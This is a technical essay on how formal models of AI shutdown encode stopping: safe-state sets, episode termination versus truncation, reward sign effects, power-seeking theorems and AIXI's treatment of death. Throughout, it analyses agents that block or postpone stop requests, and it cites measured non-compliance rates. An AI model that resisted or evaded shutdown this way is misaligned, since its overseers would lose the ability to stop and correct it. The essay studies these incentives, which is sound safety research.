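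The bound also depends on how the safe states are encoded, because the formula includes their number. Splitting "off" into nine states that behave identically makes the bound nine times looser, although the system is no more likely to fail. A modeler who wants a tight bound therefore has a reason to merge safe states, even if they describe different conditions of the warehouse.

Playing dead does not invalidate this result, because the measure compares the same list of states before and after the change, so no new standby state can appear. The fixed list is also a limitation, since a new setting may well contain situations that the test didn't. Gunter and colleagues add that a more capable model may be better at telling tests from deployment, which would move the embeddings further apart and weaken the bound.

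Recent measurements suggest that ordinary changes of setting can greatly affect whether a model complies with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, the language model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests on one set of coding tasks and 11.7% on another. Fable 5's rate on the second set was 0% with a protocol for checking who had sent the request and 23% without it. These changes of setting are too large for the results to contradict a theorem about small changes, but a developer would want a guarantee to cover them.

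### Stopping late

Both measures of safety can count an agent as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while. Gunter and colleagues show that adding a 1/N chance of entering the safe set at every step makes an MDP count as safe under the first measure. This change can be made arbitrarily small by increasing N, but it can still raise the probability of eventually stopping from 0 to 1. For example, a robot might block every stop request but have a one-in-a-million chance per step of a permanent power failure. Its expected time to shutdown would be a million steps, or between eleven and twelve days if each step lasts one second.

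The definition does not include a shutdown request, whereas Carey and Everitt's stricter shutdown instructability requires the agent to stop whenever someone asks. For a robot that always stops immediately when asked, the time to shutdown mostly measures how long people wait to ask.

Experimenters can instead measure what an agent does from the moment of the shutdown request. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures how many commands an agent runs after receiving a halt order. *ShutdownMod* classifies a decision to postpone shutdown as non-compliance. Explicit postponements and refusals made up 70.5% of the non-compliant responses in its recorded developer sessions. An agent that postpones and then stops would fail the *ShutdownMod* test but could still count as safe under Gunter and colleagues' definition.

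A modeler can include the shutdown request and a deadline in the state, then exclude late stops from the safe set. This flexibility is an advantage over a single "off" state, but the theorems take the set as given and cannot show that it is the right one. If the modeler leaves a background job out of the state, a robot that stops in one step gets a perfect score even if the job keeps running.

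## Shutdown as the end of an episode

Many reinforcement learning tasks come in episodes, so a modeler can represent shutdown by ending the episode. The model then needs no "off" state or list of safe states, and it has no steps after shutdown. This is still equivalent to giving the robot a reward of 0 for every step it is off, because the return is a sum of rewards and missing steps add nothing to it.

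Ending the episode is therefore equivalent to entering an absorbing state whose reward is always zero. Researchers often use this equivalence to write the return of finite and endless tasks with one formula, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains. If the warehouse robot complies, its episode ends after step 0 and its return is 0. Blocking the request still gives a return of 7, as before, so the robot blocks it.

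### Why the zero matters

Adding a constant to every reward can change decisions if shutdown ends the episode, but not in a task that never ends. Suppose the modeler subtracts 2 from every reward from step 1 on, so that each step of work earns −1. Blocking is now worth −2 − 9 = −11. Complying is still worth 0, because there are no later rewards to subtract from, so the robot complies.

If "off" is instead an absorbing state, and the modeler also subtracts 2 from its original reward of 0, complying is worth −2 × 9 = −18. Blocking is still better by 7, as it was before the subtraction.

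| Change to every reward from step 1 | Blocking | Complying, if the episode ends | Complying, if "off" continues and its reward changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −7.2 |
| Subtract 2 | −11 | 0 | −18 |

Adding a constant c to every reward can change the optimal behavior whenever the agent influences how long the episode is. If an episode lasts T steps, the constant adds c × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return, or c × T without discounting. A positive constant therefore favors policies that prolong the episode, and a negative one favors policies that finish it early. If a task never ends, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

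Subtracting 2 from the rewards for work and nothing from the end of the episode has the same effect as leaving work at 1 and paying the robot 2 for each step off. That is too much, if the aim is a robot that accepts shutdown without seeking it. Working forever at −1 per step is worth −10, so this robot would end its own episode unasked if it could. Subtracting 0.8 avoids the problem. Work still earns 0.2 per step, which is better than nothing, but not by enough to repay the penalty for blocking. A designer can therefore produce a robot that resists shutdown, accepts it or seeks it by changing a constant that would have no effect in a continuing task. (AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, is sensitive to the range of its rewards for a related reason.)

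### Termination and truncation

An episode can also end for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and restart it from a different state, so that the agent gains more varied experience. Stopping an episode when the task would otherwise have continued is called truncation. Termination is an end that is part of the task itself, such as a walking robot falling over.

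The difference between termination and truncation matters because many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. They adjust their estimate of a state's value toward a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When an episode terminates, no more rewards follow, so the target is the last reward alone. Pardo and colleagues argue that after a truncation the target should still include the estimated value of the next state, because the agent could have gone on collecting rewards from there.

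Suppose the warehouse robot learns the value of working from training runs that stop after every two steps of work. The correct value is 10. If the algorithm treats each cutoff as a termination, half of its targets are 1 and half are 1 + 0.9v, where v is its current estimate. The estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.45v, at about 1.8. Blocking the stop request then appears to be worth −2 + 0.9 × 1.8, or about −0.4, so the robot complies. Once the error is corrected, the estimated value of blocking rises to 7 and the robot blocks. Two steps is an unusually short episode. With twenty-step episodes, the estimated value of working is about 6.9, which is still too low but high enough that the robot blocks.

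Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move earned −1, staying in place earned 0, and every episode ended after three steps unless the agent reached a goal first. An agent that treated the time limit as an ordinary termination, and could not observe the remaining time, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. A third agent, which kept bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to go to the more valuable goal from anywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit.

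Bootstrapping at the time limit had the same benefit for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. An agent trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

### What the agent leaves behind

Sometimes the time limit is a real part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that the state must then include the remaining time, because otherwise two situations with different futures look the same to the agent. In their simplest example, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there earns −1. The best policy is to stay in A until the last moment and then jump. If the episode has more than one step, an agent that cannot observe the time can do no better than stay in A.

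"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) reports that telling agents how much time remained significantly improved performance and made training more stable in 19 simulated control tasks. The Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a fall after the episode ended would not have affected its return.

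These agents did what their training rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that knows when it will be shut down. If shutdown ends the episode, no later event can affect the return. A warehouse robot that expects to be off at step 1 has no reason to put down the pallet it is holding, unless the modeler penalizes it for holding the pallet before the episode ends. Nayebi's null state has the same problem. Because the next episode starts afresh, the model also cannot represent a repair, a restart or a pallet left hanging over the aisle.

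### A stop needs a flag

For years, a common software interface for these experiments reported both kinds of ending with a single flag called "done". Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the OpenAI Gym library, has used two flags since version 0.26, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the old and new targets as

old target = reward + (1 − done) × γ × value of next state

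new target = reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × value of next state

Each flag is 1 if that kind of ending has occurred and 0 otherwise. The old formula removed the value of the next state after any ending, while the new one removes it only after a termination. *Handling Time Limits*, by the library's maintainers at the Farama Foundation, calls the old calculation incorrect for truncated episodes.

A programmer who models a stop request now has to flag it as either termination or truncation. A comment in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* distinguishes termination, which comes from the environment as part of the MDP, from the truncation signal that a time limit adds. An operator's stop button for a warehouse robot could fit either description. The button is a physical part of the warehouse, which would suggest termination, but the operator presses it for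 reasons outside the robot's task, which would suggest truncation.

Whether the programmer marks a stop as a termination or a truncation can determine whether the robot learns to comply. Suppose that blocking is worth 7, and that when the robot complies during training, the run stops and the last recorded state is the robot standing in the aisle, ready to work. If the programmer marks the stop as a termination, the target for complying is 0, so the robot learns to block. If the programmer marks it as a truncation, the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, which it values at 10. The target for complying is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot learns to comply.

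Pardo and colleagues support bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment did not cause, so their method covers this case. But it works only because the robot learns a value that is wrong about its own future, in which it is off and earns nothing. It also requires other training runs in which the robot keeps working from that aisle. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the warehouse would predict the missing rewards and block the shutdown.

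### Survival bias

When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents without discounting and without letting them observe the time, one learned to stay in place and collect the bonus it received for each step without falling. A reward that is positive at every step gives an agent a reason to prolong the episode, even if it gets nothing done. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that a family of imitation learning methods had this bias even though no one had specified it.

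In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward chosen by a designer. Some methods train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is close to 1 for steps that look like the expert's and close to 0 for others. The agent's reward increases with D, and one common formula for it is −log(1 − D).

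This reward is never negative, and the methods gave nothing after an episode ended, so ending was always the least rewarding outcome. Another common formula, log D, is never positive. It has the opposite effect because the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example of a task with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The imitator could instead go to the middle, return to the start and then follow the expert's route. With the first formula and γ at 0.99, the step from the start to the middle earns about 0.3, the step from the middle to the goal earns about 0.48 and the step back to the start earns roughly 0. The expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour has a return of about 1.06, so the imitator earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

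They tested how much of the methods' success came from this bias by replacing the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every step. Every step then earned the same positive reward, so the agent could learn only to make episodes last longer. On Hopper, where the main difficulty is staying upright, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without using any demonstrations. It outperformed behavioral cloning, a method that copies the expert's actions directly.

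The bias was harmful on tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual reality headsets guide a simulated robot arm to one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block up against another. An agent trained on 600 of these demonstrations with the reward that is never negative completely failed to learn the behavior.

They put the absorbing state back and let the discriminator learn its reward from the demonstrations. This reward is high if experts finish quickly, because being finished then looks like expert behavior, and low if they keep going. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. The team could have calculated the total of all later rewards directly as γ × r/(1 − γ), where r is the learned reward, but training was much less stable that way.

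These experiments had no stop requests, but they are good evidence that the sign of the reward alone can teach an agent to avoid the end of an episode, without any goal of self-preservation. The solution also suggests that the warehouse robot's missing rewards could be learned from demonstrations in which somebody receives a stop request and complies. It is an open question whether this would produce a value of r in the right range, because Kostrikov and colleagues were trying to match an expert's performance, not to make an agent easy to stop.

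### Goals that fit the training

The agents in these experiments learned from rewards that researchers could inspect. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar ask whether an agent that has learned its own goal during training would accept shutdown in a situation it has never encountered. They represent the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. They also add a premise about which reward functions are likely, whereas the orbit argument counted reward functions without giving a reason to think that any of them was likely.

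Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that make the agent's behavior in training optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level both fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to select any goal in the compatible set.

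In one shutdown setting, the agent arrives in a state that it never visited in training. One action leads to a terminal state, which represents shutdown. The other actions lead elsewhere, and the agent can't return to any state from its training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on the agent's behavior in training, so if a reward function is compatible with that behavior, so is every reward function made by shuffling its rewards for the new states.

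The proof compares the terminal state with a recurrent state, one the agent can make sure it revisits. The warehouse's charging dock is recurrent because the robot can stay there. If the robot reaches the dock at step 1 and stays, its discounted number of visits, counted from step 1, is 10. If it shuts down instead, it visits the terminal state once.

Suppose that shutdown has a reward of 20, which counts once, and the dock has a reward of 1, which counts ten times. Shutdown is worth 20 and the dock is worth 10, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and the dock is worth 200, so the robot goes to the dock. In general, if one visit to the terminal state is worth more than several visits to a recurrent state, the terminal state must have the higher reward. Swapping the rewards lets the agent collect the higher one several times, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

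If n recurrent states each offer more than one discounted visit, the swap works with each of them. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has n partners that favor avoiding it, and no two of these functions share a partner. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 3/4 when n = 3 and 99/100 when n = 99.

A recurrent state qualifies more easily when γ is high, because the agent gives more weight to later visits. With γ at 0.9, the discounted visits to a dock where the robot can stay add up to more than one if the dock is at most 22 steps away. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. Turner and colleagues needed a good deal of symmetry to get results for an arbitrary γ, whereas this proof needs only a high enough γ.

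### One visit and no negative rewards

The proof needs less symmetry because of two features of the encoding. The first is that the agent receives the terminal state's reward only once, on arrival. For the warehouse robot, complying is then worth 0.9 × r instead of 9 × r, so the robot complies only if r is above about 7.8, compared with 0.78 when the absorbing state gave its reward at every step.

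Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward. In a continuing task this would not limit the model, since the modeler could add a constant to make all the rewards positive. The assumption is substantial when shutdown ends the episode, because it means that nothing that could happen to the agent while it is running is worse than the zero rewards that follow shutdown. It also lets the proof ignore the states the agent passes through on its way to the recurrent state, since they can only add to its return.

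Suppose the terminal state has a reward of −1 and the dock has a reward of −0.5, and that discounted visits to the dock total ten. Shutdown is then worth −1 and the dock −5, so the robot shuts down even though the dock has the higher reward. Swapping the rewards makes shutdown worth −0.5 and the dock −10, so the robot still shuts down, by a larger margin. Repeated visits raise the dock's value when its reward is positive but lower it when the reward is negative.

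Subtracting a constant from every reward can change shutdown from never optimal to always optimal. In one example, "off" and three docks are each one step away, blocking shutdown has no penalty, and the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order. The best dock always has a reward of at least 3 and ten discounted visits, so it is worth at least 30, while "off" is worth at most 4, so shutdown is never best. Subtracting 5 from every reward gives −4, −3, −2 and −1. The best dock is then worth at most −10 and "off" is worth at least −4, so shutdown is always best.

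| Rewards in each of the 24 permutations | Shutdown is best if "off" pays once | Shutdown is best if "off" keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

If the terminal state keeps giving reward, it also has 1/(1 − γ) = 10 discounted visits. No recurrent state can have more, because this is the count for a state the agent is in at every step. The argument that several visits are better than one therefore no longer applies. If the robot can stay at a dock one step away, the dock and the terminal state have equal visits, and the swap still works whatever the signs of the rewards. This gives a share of 1/4, the same as the orbit count.

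If the dock is two steps away, swapping its reward with that of "off" may not change the robot's choice, because the dock gets nine discounted visits and "off" gets ten. Suppose "off" has a reward of 1, the dock has 0.95, and the step in between earns nothing. Shutdown is then worth 10 and the dock 8.55. After the swap, shutdown is worth 9.5 and the dock 9, so the robot shuts down in both cases. The disadvantage of arriving late disappears only as γ approaches 1, the limit Turner and colleagues used for their conclusion about shutdown.

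Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax. They do not list the assumption of a single reward, although the theorem depends on it just as much. Both assumptions can be reasonable, since a machine that is off may well receive nothing and some tasks have no losses to avoid. But a goal such as preventing accidents is easiest to write with negative rewards, and under this encoding, an agent with that goal can avoid every future loss by shutting down.

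### Whether the goals are equally likely

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's premise that training is equally likely to produce any reward function compatible with the training data. In his example, a person who has learned not to steal finds a pet albino snake unattended and walks away, despite having no earlier experience with albino snakes. The premise implies that a reward function that favors stealing the snake is just as likely as one that favors leaving it.

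Thorstad argues that current AI systems instead learn to represent features of situations, such as theft or danger, and respond to those features in new cases, though not perfectly. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests might recognize one in a state it has never visited. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that their shutdown setting is common, or that agents in it would do anything catastrophic.

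The objection is valid because Krakovna and Kramar's model gives each state a separate reward, so the rewards of familiar states provide no information about the rewards of new ones. If a robot's reward instead depended on a few features, including whether someone asked it to stop and whether it stopped, training could determine how much each feature counts in every state, including new ones. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the dock may then result in a reward function that no weighting of these features can produce, so the robot could not have learned it.

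Even without features, the conclusion is sensitive to the premise about how likely each reward function is. If training made each reward function that favors shutdown nine times as likely as each of its partners, and there were three partners for each, the robot would shut down with a probability of 3/4. With 99 partners for each, a reward function that favors shutdown would have to be more than 99 times as likely as each partner for shutdown to be the more probable choice. The theorem doesn't determine which ratio is realistic, because that depends on what the robot learned.

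CoinRun is evidence for both sides. The agent carried over a feature from training, as Thorstad would expect, but it was the wrong one. If all the goals compatible with its training had been equally likely, the agent would probably have gone to some arbitrary part of the level. Similarly, a robot that has only received stop requests when its work was finished could learn to stop at that point and ignore a request that arrives in the middle of a job. Thorstad accepts that agents may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training, but he points out that the theorem does not show this.

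## Death as missing probability in the AIXI model

The encodings so far all mark shutdown explicitly, as a state, a labeled set of states or a last step. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has no such marker but can still assign a probability to its own death. It is the central model of universal artificial intelligence, which *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) describes as a formal theory of acting intelligently in an unknown environment.

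At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it considers every environment a computer program could generate. Environments with shorter programs start with more weight, and AIXI updates the weights as percepts arrive. It picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward under these weights. The model has no states, and its probabilities may depend on the entire history of actions and percepts. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves only as an ideal.

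Some of the programs in the mixture stop producing percepts at some point, for example because they get stuck in a loop. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. A function with this property is called a semimeasure, and its shortfall at a given step is

L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

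If the warehouse robot used AIXI's method, it might assign probability 0.7 to a percept of normal work and 0.2 to a percept of a jammed conveyor. If no other percepts are possible, the missing probability, L, is 0.1.

### When no percept arrives

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that L is the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies at that step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

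Missing probability is provably equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Any environment with missing probability can be given a "death percept" whose probability is the missing amount, L, whose reward is 0, and which repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities then add up to 1. The new terms in the expected return are all multiplied by 0, so every policy has the same value as before. An agent can therefore act as if it had a death state worth 0 even though no designer wrote one into the model.

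If the warehouse robot is certain to be shut down after complying, L is 1 at the next step. Complying is worth 0 and blocking is worth 7, the same values as when shutdown ends the episode. The encoding also handles uncertain shutdown easily. Suppose that after blocking, each step carries a 10% chance of a fatal breakdown. This constant risk works like a second discount factor. The robot receives the reward for step t with probability 0.9^t, and discounting multiplies it by another 0.9^t, so each step counts 0.81 times as much as the one before. The work is then worth 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26, and blocking is worth about 2.26.

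The equivalence holds only if rewards the agent received before it died still count. Leike and Hutter point out that an older definition of AIXI's value function counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further rewards. An agent that uses the older definition takes the tiny reward. If an operator offered the warehouse robot a reward of 100 at step 0 for complying, that choice would be worth 0 under the older definition, and the robot would block. Under the newer definition, it would be worth 100.

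### The sign of the rewards

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its true environment and maximizes expected reward in it. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If its rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes an action that leads to such a death whenever one is available. Death's value stays at 0 when the other rewards shift, as shutdown's does when it ends an episode. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

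The theorems leave out uncertain death, and an agent with positive rewards may well gamble on it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards count 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

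2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore chooses the safe action. If the risky reward were 4 instead of 2, the same sum would be 4/3 and the agent would take the risk, even though all its rewards are positive.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't rely on a condition that the agent must not violate and that a clever agent might get around. They call the idea tentative, and admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

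The more immediate problem is that the agent won't do any work. Gunter and colleagues note that an agent that shuts itself down at once is fairly safe but not very useful. To get work out of it, its operators would have to keep it away from its off switch. They would then depend on the agent being too incompetent to find another way to stop, and any other way it found might be harmful.

### Belief in survival

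AIXI has to learn from experience how dangerous its environment is. But it can never observe its own death, and every percept it receives is evidence that it has survived so far.

Suppose an agent gives even odds to two worlds. In the safe world, nothing can kill it. In the dangerous world, it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and everything else is the same. The safe world predicts each new percept with a probability of 1 and the dangerous world predicts it with a probability of 0.9, so each survived step multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After n steps, the probability of the dangerous world is

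0.9^n / (1 + 0.9^n)

After twenty steps, 0.9^n is about 0.122, so this probability is 0.122/1.122, or about 11%.

| Steps survived | Probability of the dangerous world | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1% | 0.1% |

The true chance of dying in the dangerous world is 10% at every step, including the step after the forty-fourth.

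Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart, made by spreading the missing probability over the possible percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. As long as the agent lives, its belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one, and it falls each time the agent survives a step that carried a risk of death. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, given the actions it actually takes, goes to 0 whatever the true chance is.

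The agent's calculation is correct. If 1,000 agents start in each world, about 122 in the dangerous world and all 1,000 in the safe world survive twenty steps. About 11% of the survivors are therefore in the dangerous world, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. An engineer watching one surviving agent from outside would reach the same figure. But the engineer can also look at the 878 agents that died, while a survivor learns only from its own history, so its experience can never make it believe more strongly that it is in the dangerous world. The long-run theorem also applies to few agents in a world this dangerous, since only 12% survive twenty steps and about 1% survive forty-four.

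### Actions the agent has never tried

An agent that has never been switched off has evidence that its usual behavior is safe, but has learned nothing about the actions it avoids. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment in which one action is always harmless and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI with positive rewards never jumps. An agent that stays put receives the same percepts whether or not jumping is fatal, so AIXI never updates its belief about whether jumping is fatal.

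For the warehouse robot, the untried action may be complying. Suppose complying ends the robot with probability d, and otherwise the robot goes on working from step 1. Complying is then worth 9 × (1 − d), which exceeds the 7 for blocking if d is below 2/9. A robot that thinks complying is equally likely to be harmless or to be fatal half the time estimates d at 1/4. It values complying at 6.75, so it blocks, and its estimate stays at 1/4 because it has not tried complying.

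If the same robot had already complied with one request and survived, the probability that complying is dangerous would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and d would have fallen to 1/6. Complying would be worth 7.5, so the robot would comply. It would still value shutdown at 0 and would comply only because it expected to survive, though an operator might mistake its compliance for a sign that drills had taught it to accept shutdown.

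Forcing an agent to test everything is not a good solution. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under an assumption about how difficult the environment is, that agents guaranteed to eventually learn the best behavior have to try everything over and over. They therefore end up destroyed, or so incapacitated that they can no longer get themselves destroyed. AIXI avoids this because it leaves some of its beliefs untested.

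### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and a program that stops may simply be a model with no further predictions. They say they know of no strong argument that such stopping tends to coincide with a chance of dying. They propose interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

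On this reading, AIXI's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. It contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the earlier example, normal work had a probability of 0.7, a jam had 0.2 and 0.1 was missing, so the set runs from 0.8 for work and 0.2 for a jam to 0.7 for work and 0.3 for a jam. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the policy's lowest expected utility across the set. The agent picks the policy with the highest such value.

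This changes what a history that stops is worth:

death reading: rewards received so far

ignorance reading: rewards received so far + the lowest total that could still follow

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the lowest total that could follow is 0 and the readings agree. Otherwise they can lead to opposite decisions. In the perilous environment, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Counting that reward raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, while playing safe is still worth 1, so the agent takes the risk.

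The death and ignorance readings differ just as much for the warehouse robot. Suppose that complying leaves all the probability missing, and that the only possible rewards from step 1 on are 0 and 1. Both readings then value complying at 0, and the robot blocks. If the modeler subtracts 2 from every reward, blocking is worth −11. The death reading still values complying at 0, as when shutdown ends the episode, so the robot complies. The ignorance reading lowers the value of complying to −18, as with an absorbing state whose reward shifts along with the others, so the robot still blocks.

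An agent that interprets missing probability as ignorance has no reason to seek it, no matter how negative its rewards are, so Martin and colleagues' tripwire does not work on such an agent.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, however, that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped predicting and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The robot that estimated d at 1/4 would then value complying at 9 instead of 6.75, and would comply.

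The death reading also has the advantage of letting anyone modeling shutdown give a finite history any utility, within a continuity condition. For example, a utility of 8 for the history in which the robot complies and then stops would make it comply. Under the ignorance reading, the modeler can't choose this utility freely, because the possible continuations determine what the history is worth. Missing probability then means only that a model has run out of predictions, so the modeler needs another way to represent shutdown, such as a stream of blank percepts.

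Neither reading is clearly established. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, because its values can be approximated from below in some cases where the death reading's cannot, but this doesn't settle what the missing probability means. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification. He also describes the paper as early work without complete proofs, and says that any safety application would come much later.

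### A stop without an operator

The model includes how much probability is missing but not why, so it represents a power failure, a crash and an operator's decision in the same way if each leaves 10% of the probability missing. A request to stop can appear in the history as an observation, but it has no special role in Martin and colleagues' theorems. An agent that values death at 0 has no reason to treat such a request differently from a warning that its battery is about to fail.

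AIXI cannot represent an operator interfering with the machine that computes its actions, because it models itself as standing outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI can predict that the screen will go dark, but this need not count as death, because no probability would be missing if blank percepts kept arriving.

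The encoding does not represent restarts either. Each step is one exchange of an action and a percept, so if operators switch the robot off and later back on, the next percept may follow directly from the last one. In the model, the robot loses no steps of work, however long it was off. If it is certain of a restart, complying is worth 9 and it complies, even if the pause lasts a year. With an absorbing state and rewards that continued while the robot was off, a pause of three steps was enough to make it block the shutdown. Each restart also counts as a survived step, so repeated pauses lower the robot's estimate of the chance that the next stop will be permanent, whatever its operators intend.

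## Shutdown as doing nothing while the world goes on

A modeler can also keep the warehouse running after the stop and represent the robot's absence with an action that does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines this null action, or no-op, as having the same effect as the agent being off for that time step. Time passes, other machines move, and the reward at each step depends on what happens in the warehouse, whatever the cause.

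A robot that is off for good takes the null action, written ∅, at every step. The value of a state s under this null policy is

V∅(s) = R(s, ∅) + γ × (expected V∅ of the next state)

where R(s, ∅) is the reward for doing nothing in s. Complying with the stop request is still worth the discounted sum of the rewards from step 1 on, but now the model of the warehouse supplies them.

If all these rewards equal r, complying is worth 9r and the encoding reduces to an absorbing state. If they vary, a modeler can still find a constant reward with the same discounted sum, but the constant may depend on the state in which the robot stops. Suppose a robot stops with a pallet in the air, and the pallet falls at step 3, giving a reward of −10. If all other rewards are 0, complying is worth −7.29 in that state, compared with 0 when the robot stops in an empty aisle.

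The null action alone doesn't keep the robot off. If the robot can choose again at step 1, it can do nothing at step 0, return to work and collect 9, which is better than blocking. The modeler therefore has to remove the robot's other actions after the stop, or include someone who replaces its choices with the null action.

### The conveyor

Suppose that before the request arrives, the robot starts a conveyor that moves the pallets slightly more slowly than the robot and earns 0.9 per step while the robot is shut down. There is only enough work for one of them, so the reward is still 1 per step while the robot works. Complying is now worth 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and blocking is still worth 7, so the robot complies.

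The conveyor that the robot started keeps running after the robot is shut down. If the operator wanted to stop the robot because the pallets were going to the wrong customers, they are still going there. The robot accepts shutdown because shutdown now barely interferes with its goal. With an absorbing state, the designer had to set a reward between 7/9 and 1 for being off to make the robot compliant. Here the robot has arranged such a reward itself by starting the conveyor. If it could foresee the shutdown request one step ahead, it would give up as much as 0.9 × (8.1 − 7) = 0.99 in reward to do so.

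The result depends on the conveyor replacing the robot. If there were enough work for both, blocking would be worth −2 + 9 × 1.9 = 15.1, and the robot would block. The result also depends on how long the conveyor lasts. If it runs for 18 steps and then jams for good, complying is worth about 6.9 and the robot blocks. One more step brings the value of complying to just over 7, and the robot complies.

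### Doing nothing as a point of comparison

Researchers also use the null action to measure side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for delivering pallets may forget to penalize it for crushing a crate on the way. An impact measure penalizes changes to the world in general, so the designer doesn't have to list every side effect. It needs a baseline situation to compare with and a way to measure the deviation from it.

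Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for that goal. The agent's new reward is

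R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

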